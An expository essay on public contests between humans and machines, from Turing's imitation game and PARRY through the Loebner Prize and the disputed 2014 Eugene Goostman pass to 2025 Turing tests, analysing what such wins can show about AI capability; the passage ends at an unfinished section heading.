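# What public human-versus-machine contests have shown about AI capability

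## Public contests between humans and machines, and what a win is supposed to prove

In a public contest between humans and machines, organisers compare a machine with people before an audience and announce a result. Since 1991 organisers have matched machines with people in conversation, chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the board game Go and formal debate, and judges have compared machine-made music and pictures with people's work. Most of the interest in these events lies in the further claim that the machine has some human ability, but the score alone does not establish this.

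A benchmark also produces a score, but without a public event. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds what the score is supposed to represent. In GSM8K, one of its examples, the tasks are grade-school word problems, the metric counts exact matches with the correct answer, and the score is supposed to represent multi-step mathematical reasoning. Researchers can run the same fixed set of tasks on any model as often as they like, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) attributes much of the influence of benchmarks to this. A public contest usually happens once, with one set of opponents and judges.

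Like a public contest, a product demonstration has an audience, but it needs no opponent or score. A company picks the tasks and shows what its system does with them. In practice the two are hard to separate, because companies have built and promoted many of the machines that compete. Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, compared the chess match won by IBM's Deep Blue with the Go match won by DeepMind's AlphaGo and found that the companies mixed story, game and spectacle to promote their products.

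In a controlled experiment, researchers assign people or conditions at random so that they can tell what caused a difference in the outcome. Random assignment does not establish whether the outcome measures the ability in question, or whether the finding holds for other people, tasks and systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats both of these as separate from the question of cause.

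### Turing's imitation game

The design of the conversation contests comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions both to work out which is which. They type their answers to hide their voices. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question in this first version of the test becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

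Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part. This gives what most people now mean by a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must say who is human and who is a machine. The judge may talk to a human and a machine at once and choose between them, which is a three-party test, or talk to a single hidden partner, which is a two-party test. Turing knew the two-party form as the viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

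Turing conceded that the imitation game might be unfair to the machine. A man who tried to pass for a computer would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise lose because it thinks in a way quite unlike a man's. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, gives the standard view that success is supposed to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so a loss does not show that a machine lacks intelligence.

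Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would tell machine from human correctly at most 70 per cent of the time. That means being wrong at least three times in ten. Guessing would produce five wrong answers in ten, so a machine could meet this prediction and still fall well short of a perfect imitation. Some later organisers treated Turing's figure as a pass mark.

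Alan Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields, and noted that many people would start with something abstract, such as chess.

### What a contest can score

In conversation contests, a program usually scores by being taken for human. At the first Loebner Prize contest, in Boston on 8 November 1991, ten judges conversed with six programs and two hidden humans, then ranked them from least to most human-like. Each judge also drew a line across the ranking to separate machines from people. Shieber reports that, on average, both humans ranked above every program. Five of the ten judges, however, put the best program on the human side of the line. The same results could therefore be reported as a loss for the machines or as a machine fooling half the judges.

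In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. This is different from doing a task well, since Turing expected a machine taking the test to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to pass as human.

A debate can instead be judged by how many votes each side gains. IBM's Project Debater met the debating champion Harish Natarajan on 11 February 2019, and the audience voted on the motion before and after. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) explain in *An autonomous debating system* that the winner is whoever pulls more votes to their side. The result therefore depends partly on what the audience believed beforehand.

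*Being preferred* means that people like a work better or rate it more highly than others. This is the usual measure in comparisons of music and pictures, but Slonim and colleagues also applied it to speeches, outside live debates. For each of 78 motions, they collected up to nine opening speeches, some by machines and some by people. Paid raters judged the speeches blind, in random order, and could rate a speech highly without changing their minds about the motion. Project Debater's speeches scored above those of the other automatic systems and below those of expert human debaters.

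Finally, there is *winning under fixed rules*, as in chess, where the result doesn't depend on a judge's impression. Computer Weekly's *AI*, a short history of matches between people and machines, gives the score of Deep Blue's 1997 match against the world champion Garry Kasparov as two wins, one loss and three draws. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, calls this kind of test "peer confrontation" and notes that it is limited because the result depends on who else took part.

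### From a win to an ability

What would it mean for a machine to have an ability? *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The same work separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on an occasion. A contest supplies a performance. To get from there to the competence, one needs five premises:

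1. Authorship: the machine produced the performance unaided.
2. Scoring: the score reflects the performance, and not staging, judges or chance.
3. Comparison: the human opponent, under comparable conditions, stands for human ability.
4. Task: the task requires the ability claimed.
5. Transfer: the result holds outside the event.

Examiners face a similar problem. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015) sets out Kane's framework, which divides the path from an observed performance to a decision about a candidate into four inferences: scoring the performance, generalising from that score to the test setting, extrapolating to the real world, and acting on the result. Under this framework, evidence is most needed for the most questionable inferences. An examiner can usually assume that the candidate wrote the answers, and doesn't need an opponent for the candidate to beat. With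 a machine, both authorship and the comparison with an opponent are open to question, so the argument needs a premise about each.

A machine can't be credited with a win if a person secretly did the work, as with the chess-playing Turk, an eighteenth-century "automaton" with a human player inside. Credit is less clear when people designed the machine. Hernández-Orallo suggests that Deep Blue's research team, with the help of a powerful computer, was what actually defeated Kasparov. This has some merit, but if human design ruled out credit, no machine that people have built could ever be credited with a win. The useful question is who or what chose the moves during play. Machine-learning researchers assume a similar condition when they count a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline (the people the machine is measured against, and the conditions they work under).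 *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises this convention.

Of the threats to scoring, chance is the easiest to quantify. If ten judges each tossed a coin to decide whether a program was a person, there would be about a 62 per cent chance that at least five would call it a person. Large samples remove this problem. In Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, judges picked the language model GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a particular kind of young person, as the human in 185 of 254 rounds. Guessing would give about 127, and rarely more than 143. But a larger sample can't correct a score distorted by the way a contest was staged.

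*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and machines the same instructions, answer format and tools when comparing them. It also recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Public contests tend to invite one champion instead. That can make a win more impressive, since a machine that beats the best player under equal conditions would presumably beat most others. But this inference depends heavily on the conditions being equal, and a single champion's loss reveals little about the range of human ability. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites a warning by Firestone that differences in how people and machines receive a task may hide what either can do.

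The task premise is the hardest to check. Even researchers with many tests struggle with it. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more like each other than like a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. One benchmark intended to measure social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A contest has the same problem and provides far less data. After Deep Blue's win, commentators disagreed about what winning at chess requires. Computer Weekly said the machine was not "a true AI" because it searched by brute force. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, whom *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes, thought it had "played like a human" in the second game.

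A contest result may not transfer to other conditions even when the contest has no other flaw. Suppose a radio station stages a contest in recognising birds by their song. A program on an offline laptop and six experienced birdwatchers hear the same 200 recordings, all from one valley, once each and through the same headphones or their electronic equivalent. Ornithologists who saw the birds singing supplied the answers. The program names 188 birds correctly and the best birdwatcher 171.

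The program did its own work, the marking was sound, the opponents were good and faced the same conditions, and the contest tested the skill in question, telling birds apart by ear. But many songbirds have local dialects, and the program had learned only those of the valley. In a wood 300 kilometres away, it correctly named 90 birds out of 200, while the birdwatchers did about as well as before. The win was genuine, but it showed only that the program could recognise the birds of one valley, and the station had claimed more than that.

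### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could win everywhere, against anyone, and still lack the ability the contests are meant to test. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says.

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. In Block's thought experiment, a very large team of clever programmers with a very large grant lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the list, and when the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out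 the second line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, picks one and types out the fourth, and so on for the hour.

Such a machine would be able to carry on any conversation of that length. Yet it has, in his phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

Block's stored-list machine shows that conversing sensibly for an hour does not, in principle, require intelligence. The task premise therefore fails, which is a different fault from cheating. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies, but only because a person at the other end hears the questions. The radio would fail the authorship premise, whereas the stored-list machine selects each reply itself, with nobody listening in. We can also grant that the judges score the machine fairly, that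 its human rivals work under the same conditions, and that it would do as well at any other place or time, which leaves the task premise as the only one that fails.

One objection is that by this standard no machine could be intelligent, since people program all of them. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, however much its makers had contributed. The stored-list machine is different because a programmer thought of each joke before the machine told it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the stored-list machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. If that is right, we can still judge from behaviour alone whether a machine is intelligent.

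Another objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block assumes there are roughly 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses 100 of them. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

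The answer seems good enough for that purpose, but not for judging an actual contest, because the winner was a physical machine and no physical machine could hold such a list. Shortening the conversation doesn't shrink the list enough. The median game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages, and eight sentences at Block's rate still give 10^120 strings. But judges are predictable. In 61 per cent of those games the judge made small talk, and a program needs far fewer prepared replies for small talk than for everything a person could say. Block suggests that a modest store of replies and some conversational tricks might do as well as most people. The practical question about a winning machine is therefore how much of its performance such shortcuts could have produced, given the questions the judges actually asked.

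### Main events

The final row is a controlled experiment, included for comparison.

| Year | Event | Who or what decided the score | Announced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | First Loebner Prize contest, Boston | Ten judges from the general public | Joseph Weintraub's program won the prize for the most human-like machine |
| 1996 | Deep Blue v. Garry Kasparov, chess | Rules of chess | Kasparov won 4–2 |
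| 1997 | Deep Blue v. Garry Kasparov, rematch | Rules of chess | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson v. Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, *Jeopardy!* | Rules of the quiz show | Watson won |
| 2014 | Turing test event at the Royal Society, London | Panel of judges | Organisers announced that a program had passed |
| 2016 | AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol, Go | Rules of Go | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| 2019 | Project Debater v. Harish Natarajan | Audience votes before and after | Natarajan won |
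| 2025 | Three-party Turing tests by Jones and Bergen | Students and paid online participants | Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of rounds |

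## Passing for human: PARRY and the Loebner Prize

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built PARRY ten years before Block suggested that a modest store of replies might do as well as most people. The program played a paranoid patient in a typed psychiatric interview, and it took every reply from lists that the team had written in advance. PARRY searched each message for words and phrases that the team had classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, then raised or lowered three numbers representing fear, anger and mistrust. For example, "You are mentally ill" counted as a humiliation and raised anger. The topic and the three numbers determined which list the reply came from. When PARRY recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued with the current topic or started a new one.

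Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, tested whether specialists could tell PARRY from a real patient. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed one paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that either was a program. Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of each pair came from a computer and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They put the same question to 100 computer scientists, of whom 67 replied and 32 were right. Both groups did about as well as chance, although with only 41 replies the true figure for psychiatrists could lie anywhere between about 36 and 66 per cent.

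The judges could only read questions that somebody else had asked, and the interviewers had no reason to ask anything that would expose a machine. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports that during the interviews a team member corrected misspellings in the psychiatrists' messages before PARRY received them. The patients got the messages uncorrected. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail a stricter test in which the interviewers knew both psychiatry and computing.

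### A persona that excuses mistakes

PARRY's persona was its greatest advantage. Colby's team recorded the psychiatrists' comments during the interviews. One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed the non sequitur but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Irrelevant replies from an early version of PARRY led three clinicians to diagnose brain damage.

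A judge recognises a machine by replies that a person would be unlikely to give. Suppose, for illustration, that a program gives irrelevant answers 30 per cent of the time and an ordinary person 2 per cent. An irrelevant answer is fifteen times as likely to come from the program as from the person. But if the person is severely paranoid and gives irrelevant answers 25 per cent of the time, the same answer is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the program, so it barely helps the judge tell them apart.

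Colby and Hilf then tested a version of PARRY that produced its stock replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. They reported the results in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973). Sixty-nine psychiatrists compared its transcripts with those of patients, and 34 correctly identified the machine. The random version had done as well as the standard PARRY, which was built on a theory of paranoia. Yet psychiatrists in the same experiment found the random replies stranger, rating them 4.89 for bizarreness on average, against 2.38 for the patients. They could not tell whether the strangeness came from a machine or an illness. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking "which is the machine?" was too crude a test, and that ratings of particular qualities were more useful to anyone trying to improve a program.

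The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum replied to Colby's work with a parody. Shieber quotes Weizenbaum's announcement of a program that simulated infantile autism by responding as he supposed an autistic patient would, "not at all". It would run on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached. The parody's picture of autism is crude, but its logic is sound, because a machine that does nothing will pass if silence fits the persona.

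Weizenbaum knew how little it took to give an impression of understanding. In 1965 he had written ELIZA, a program that looked for a keyword in the user's message and answered with a phrase attached to that word. It could also turn the user's statement into a question by swapping the pronouns, so that "my" became "your". He explained in *A Computer Program for the Study of Natural Language Communication* that he named it after the Eliza of *Pygmalion* because a "teacher" could keep improving its speech. ELIZA's best-known role was a psychotherapist, who can answer almost any statement with a question.

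### The first Loebner contest

In the Loebner Prize contests the judges asked the questions themselves, though at first under tight restrictions. Hugh Loebner, an American manufacturer with a doctorate in sociology, had once hoped to write an AI program. He recalls in *Why a Loebner Prize* that even if he had succeeded, he would have had nowhere to prove that the program passed Turing's test. He pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass. His only conditions were that a contest take place every year and that somebody win a prize each time.

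The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest and describes the planning in a chapter of Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009). A committee that included Weizenbaum and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine worked on the rules for almost two years. They dropped the three-party test because it would have required an evenly matched human for every program. Instead, ten judges would visit ten terminals in turn and rank them all. The program with the highest median rank would win, and it would pass the test if its median rank equalled that of a hidden human. Each judge would also draw a line between machines and people, but this would not affect the prize.

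The committee expected open conversation to defeat any program very quickly, so it added two rules. Each terminal had a single topic, which the judge had to keep to, and the conversation had to be natural, "without trickery or guile". Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees, describes how they tried to work out what the second rule meant. One suggestion was to allow anything a judge might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, DC, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. Asking whether there were many marmosets in Washington seemed odd, but asking whether there were many in the Washington zoo seemed all right to everyone except one referee, who thought the question strayed from the topic of the city.

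The committee found the judges and the hidden humans through a newspaper advertisement that required little more than the ability to type. It interviewed the applicants and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science. The judges included an auto mechanic and a hypnotist.

About 200 people watched the conversations live on large screens at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Six programs and four hidden humans were supposed to take part, but three of the rented computers for the hidden humans would not communicate with the judges' terminals. After spending nearly two hours trying to fix the problem, the committee went ahead with only two hidden humans. It also cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about 7 to meet the reporters' deadlines. Epstein remembers the judges changing terminals every 13 minutes or so, which may include time spent moving.

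Ten judges each assessed six programs, and in eight of the 60 judgements the judge mistook the program for a person. Five judges made this mistake with Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", two with Kenneth Colby and Peter Colby's entry about problems in romantic relationships, and one with a simulated seven-year-old.

The judges made mistakes about people at much the same rate. Three of them mistook Cynthia Clay, a hidden human whose topic was Shakespeare's plays, for a computer. One explained that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Epstein adds that Clay often quoted long passages word for word, and that her replies appeared on the screen in bursts, as a computer's might. Weintraub's program, by contrast, imitated the rhythm of a person typing and correcting errors. Some of the judges' impressions may therefore have come from how the text appeared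 on the screen rather than from the conversation itself.

Weintraub's program used much the same methods as ELIZA. When a judge mentioned the weather and being ready for some fun, the program made a stock remark about the weather, then repeated the judge's own sentence with the pronouns changed, asking why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun". When the judge ended another sentence with "aren't you?", the program's garbled reply ended with "aren't i?"

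With an ordinary topic, replies like these would probably have given the program away. But Shieber notes that "whimsical conversation" is a style and not a topic, and the label led judges to expect nonsense. He called this "PARRY's finesse". At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. Both methods broke the rule against trickery. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding such an elegant loophole.

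Epstein also suspected that the program had won for the wrong reasons, because people make allowances for a jester. Half the judges took Weintraub's program for a person, but only five of the 77 audience members who handed in forms did, although they had watched the same conversations. Epstein attributes the difference to the fact that audience members could talk to one another, while each judge had to decide alone. If he is right, those judges were fooled partly because they worked alone.

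### Errors forced by the dividing line

The loss of two hidden humans also affected the scoring. The committee had told the judges that at least two terminals were human and at least two were machines. A judge who correctly recognised one of the two remaining humans but mistook the other, Clay, for a computer would therefore have had to classify a program as human to reach the minimum of two. That second mistake would have counted as a success for the machine. If all four hidden humans had taken part, the judge could have chosen one of the others instead.

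Shieber thought this might account for one or two of the errors. Epstein replied in a letter that two judges had ignored the instructions and drawn the line after a single terminal. He also pointed out that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above at least one hidden human, and that the instructions could have forced an error in only two cases.

Shieber answered that two forced errors were exactly what he had meant, and that the judges' ignoring the rules was hardly reassuring. He attributed the high rankings to the whimsical persona. The two men more or less agreed about the line. If both forced errors involved Weintraub's program, three judges in ten, rather than five, would have taken it for human without help from the rule. The rule still doesn't explain most of the errors, which seem more likely to have come from the persona and the ban on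 tricks.

### The case against the prize

Shieber objected mainly to having such a prize at all. Its stated aim was to further "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior", and he could not see how it would. The contest attracted publicity, but he did not think the publicity helped people understand AI.

Shieber also argued that the restrictions had removed the point of Turing's test. Turing chose conversation because an interrogator could use it to explore almost any field. If the judge has to stay on one topic and avoid awkward questions, fooling the judge is no longer sufficient evidence of intelligence. A single topic also doesn't make the task simple. When somebody asked Clay why the New York politician Mario Cuomo was known as "Hamlet on the Hudson", she said it was his brooding, which required some knowledge of politics as well as of Shakespeare. Shieber recommended limiting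 the task instead, for example to taking a spoken request to transfer money and writing it down correctly. But he warned that even these tests tended to reward engineering tricks.

Shieber's final objection was that the Loebner Prize was much too far ahead of the technology. He compared it with the Kremer prize, established in 1959, which offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. The *Gossamer Condor* won it in 1977. Shieber thought the Kremer prize worked because its purpose was clear and the task was just beyond what engineers could already do.

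Shieber compared the contest to an annual prize for human-powered flight set up in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner puts springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, so the sensible plan for the next contest is to build bigger springs. After 25 years the head of the committee has seen only springs, and he announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Epstein had said much the same after the Boston contest, remarking that little progress had been made in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber thought Epstein was looking for progress in the wrong place, because the work that would eventually matter need not improve anyone's chances in the next year's contest. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women", and the number of programs fell from six to three.

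Later events have supported much of this argument. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in most of Jones and Bergen's rounds. OpenAI developed the model through its work on training large language models, not through decades of refining contest entries.

In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner replied that he mainly wanted to develop the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades without formally trying it. He thought an annual prize would encourage long-term work because there would always be another contest. He also defended trying to fly with springs. He argued that if people had tried harder, they might have understood stress and strain sooner, and Mozart might have had a less painful coach journey to Vienna in 1781. Research can have unexpected benefits, but that would justify almost any prize. Rewarding the best entry every year also still favors whoever has the best short-term method.

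Dennett defended the contest more modestly, telling Shieber that it wouldn't teach people much about AI for a long time but might teach them something about social psychology in the meantime. Epstein likewise thought it revealed at least as much about the judges' failings as about the computers'. The mistakes about Clay support them to some extent, since they show that some people expected a human to know less. Shieber objected that nobody had designed the event as a controlled experiment. This seems right, because Clay's knowledge, her long quotations and the way her words appeared on the screen could each have misled the judges, and there was no way to separate their effects.

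Dennett came to share some of Shieber's doubts. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* gives his account of a reform he proposed with Danny Bobrow. Programs would first pass technical exercises, such as working out what pronouns refer to or following arguments with unstated premises, and only the best would converse with the judges. He compared the exercises to the compulsory figures in ice skating. Without them, he argued, a laboratory that had spent years building a system to understand language could lose to a hobbyist's tricks, so the best laboratories had no reason to enter. Loebner rejected the plan, and Dennett and the rest of the committee resigned.

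Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was blunter. He called the prize "obnoxious and stupid" and offered money to anyone who could persuade Loebner to abolish it, according to Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003). The magazine's reporter suspected that the prize really gave offence because it embarrassed a field that had promised far more than it delivered. The field's leaders had indeed made some very optimistic predictions. But if the leading laboratories stayed away, the entrants' poor performance is weak evidence of what those laboratories had achieved.

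### Later contests

The third contest, held in San Diego in December 1993, still had one topic per terminal, but the judges were now eight journalists. Each had two conversations with every terminal, lasting 18 minutes in all. Weintraub won for the third time. Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1994) reports that five of the eight judges mistook one of the hidden humans for a program. This person, whose topic was abortion, claimed to be pro-life, then admitted to being pro-choice and explained, "I love a good argument."

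Colby's team had come across the same problem in the early 1970s. In informal experiments, they found that joking, which Weintraub had used to make a program seem more human, could also make a person seem more like a program. When a person joked or played games instead of answering straightforwardly, ordinary judges could not tell that person from a program with a limited grasp of language.

From 1995 there were no set topics, and judges could ask trick questions or type gibberish. The standard for the main prize also rose. Loebner (2001), in *Re: Turing Test question*, explains that he wanted the winning program to deal with sound and pictures as well as text, and had argued unsuccessfully for including robotics. A program that could fool half the judges in text alone would win a silver medal, worth $25,000, but the International Herald Tribune (2001) noted that nobody had won it. Weintraub's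 program had fooled exactly half the judges in 1991, though under much easier rules.

The contest's host and arrangements varied. More than 40 programs entered in 2002, when Atlanta hosted it. Salon describes unclear rules, inconsistent judging and venue changes so late that most entrants didn't learn where the contest was until it was over. Loebner replied in Salon (2003) that the event would have gone better if he really had micromanaged it, as his critics alleged. He also defended the Turing test as "one measure of intelligence".

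Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* identifies 2008 as the year programs came closest to Turing's figure of 30 per cent. The best one fooled three of the 12 judges, or 25 per cent. With so few judges, fooling one more would have raised the figure to 33 per cent, and the organisers could have announced that a machine had met Turing's prediction.

At the 2015 contest, at Bletchley Park in England, no program fooled any of the four judges. One judge, the BBC's technology correspondent Rory Cellan-Jones, told the Bletchley Park Podcast (2015) that it had been easy to distinguish people from machines. He talked about keeping slugs off his vegetables and about his dog, Cabbage, and the programs soon could not follow the conversation.

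The rules and the judges changed over the years, so the fall from five judges in ten to three in 12 and then none in four does not show that the programs got worse. In 1991 the judges were members of the public who had to stay on one topic, while later judges could ask whatever they liked. By the mid-2000s the judges also included AI specialists and philosophers, among them Block. Over the three decades, the contests measured how well a program could avoid detection by a handful of judges during a short conversation, which depended on the rules and the judges as well as on the program. They also identified the most human-like program each year, but only among those whose makers chose to enter.

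Some entries were little more advanced than ELIZA. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records the answers that eleven programs gave when competing for a place in the final. One program, when asked whether it consented to having the conversation recorded, answered "really, tell me more" and scored zero for that answer.

By then AISB, a British society for AI research, was running the contest. Early in 2019 the organiser explained in *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019) that the traditional format had become unsustainable. The contest at Bletchley Park drew too few visitors to interest sponsors, and the same few entrants and technologies kept returning. The prize would become part of an exhibition, and programs would no longer have to compete in rounds against hidden humans.

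AISB (2019) reports that 17 chatbots were shown in Swansea in September 2019 and that more than 300 people visited. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won the prize for the most human-like chatbot, its fifth win and its fourth in a row. Accounts of how the winner was chosen differ. Some report a public vote, but the organiser had announced a panel of judges, and the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human*, published just before the event, still said there would be one. There were no further contests, and no program ever won the silver medal or the $100,000 prize.

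## The claimed Turing test pass of 2014 and the controlled tests of 2025 and 2026

While the Loebner contests were still running, a different group of organisers held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, they announced that a program had passed. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), it convinced 33 per cent of the 30 judges that it was human.

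Two of the organisers, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, published the details in *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015). Five programs took part over two days. In each five-minute round, a judge typed to a program and a hidden human at the same time, on two halves of a screen, which left about two and a half minutes for each. Each of the 30 judges met every program once, so there were 150 rounds and 300 conversations.

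After each round the judge marked each partner as human, machine or unsure. The organisers had told the judges that one partner was human and the other a machine, but they could mark both the same way on the score sheet. Ten judges failed to identify Eugene as a machine, compared with eight for Elbot, six for JFred, four for Ultra Hal and two for Cleverbot.

### From a prediction to a pass mark

Under the organisers' rule, a program passed if judges mistook it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time. They based this pass mark on Turing's prediction that interrogators would one day be wrong at least three times in ten. Eugene fooled ten of the 30 judges, the minimum needed to pass, since nine would have been exactly 30 per cent.

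Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* that Turing had never set this pass mark. Turing's criterion was that the interrogator should be wrong as often when a machine plays the game as when a man imitates a woman. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same objection in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*.

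In their reply, *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), Warwick and Shah conceded that the sentence reads more like a prediction, but pointed out that Turing gave no other figures for his test. They also quoted his remark that a "considerable portion" of a jury must be taken in. This suggests he would have accepted less than half, but it doesn't make 30 per cent the pass mark, because predicting a score doesn't make that score a pass.

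Warwick expected people to say that other programs had already passed. He answered that the 2014 judges could raise any topic, that the event had more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, and that an independent adjudicator, John Barnden of the University of Birmingham, had overseen it. Free choice of topic was an improvement on the 1991 Loebner contest, though its organisers had dropped set topics in 1995. Simultaneous comparison makes the test harder for a machine because the judge can compare it with a person. Barnden's presence is a reason to trust the count, but it has no bearing on whether 30 per cent was the right mark or which verdicts should count towards it.

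### What the judges marked

The university said that Eugene had convinced a third of the judges that it was human, but the verdicts Warwick and Shah later published support a weaker claim. The last column below gives an estimate of what each group of judges would have done if forced to pick one partner as the human.

| Eugene marked as | Hidden human marked as | Judges | Likely pick in a forced choice |
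|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 2 | Eugene |
| Human | Human | 4 | Either |
| Unsure | Machine | 1 | Eugene |
| Unsure | Unsure | 1 | Either |
| Unsure | Human | 2 | The human |
| Machine | Machine | 2 | Either |
| Machine | Unsure | 1 | The human |
| Machine | Human | 17 | The human |

Only six of the 30 judges, or 20 per cent, marked Eugene as human. Another four were unsure, and the organisers counted these in its favour because the judges had not identified the machine. Without those four, Eugene would have missed the 30 per cent mark. In the same rounds, 23 judges marked the hidden human as human.

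Warwick and Shah call their count strict because they left out three judges who recognised Eugene but misjudged or were unsure about the person. Including them would have given 13 out of 30, or 43 per cent. A forced choice would probably have lowered the score, because three judges would have picked Eugene and seven could have gone either way. If those seven had split evenly, Eugene would have won six or seven rounds out of 30, about 22 per cent.

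An "unsure" verdict counted for the machine. In one round Cleverbot sent nothing, apparently because of a technical fault, and the judge marked it "unsure". Warwick and Shah treat this as a point for Cleverbot, whose total for the whole event was only two, and note that a program could pass by staying silent.

### How Eugene kept the judges talking

In all ten conversations that gave Eugene its score, it asked where the judge came from, and in seven it asked about the judge's job. It often asked these things instead of answering a question. When one judge asked how heavy it was, Eugene said that its grandfather had taught it not to disclose such things and then asked where the judge was from. The judge, a robotics expert, still marked Eugene as human.

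Warwick and Shah think Eugene's questions helped it control the conversation. They also found its replies livelier than those of the hidden humans, who had no incentive to perform and tended to give short answers. This may be right, but they printed only the rounds Eugene won. If it asked the same questions in the 20 rounds it lost, the questions don't explain much of its success.

Some of the replies look like responses to a single word or punctuation mark. A judge who typed "greeting!" got "Calm down, please" one second later. Another judge claimed to live in "a prison of abstractions", and Eugene asked to hear more about prison, much as ELIZA might have done. Bennie Mols, a science writer who was one of the 30 judges, writes in Communications of the ACM that he recognised a program in one of his rounds because it sent long replies too quickly for a person to have typed them and mentioned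 "my makers".

Eugene's creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a 13-year-old boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. Shanahan thought this bent the rules. Warwick and Shah replied that a program needs some character to imitate human conversation, and that Eugene seldom revealed the details of its own. Eugene gave its age in only one of the ten conversations, but at least four of the six judges who took it for a person also took it for a non-native speaker of English. Those judges could attribute its mistakes to English not being its first language without knowing anything about the boy, as psychiatrists had attributed PARRY's to illness.

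Outsiders could not check any of this in June 2014. David Auerbach complained in Slate (2014) that the organisers had released neither the winning version of the program nor the transcripts.

### What thirty judges can show

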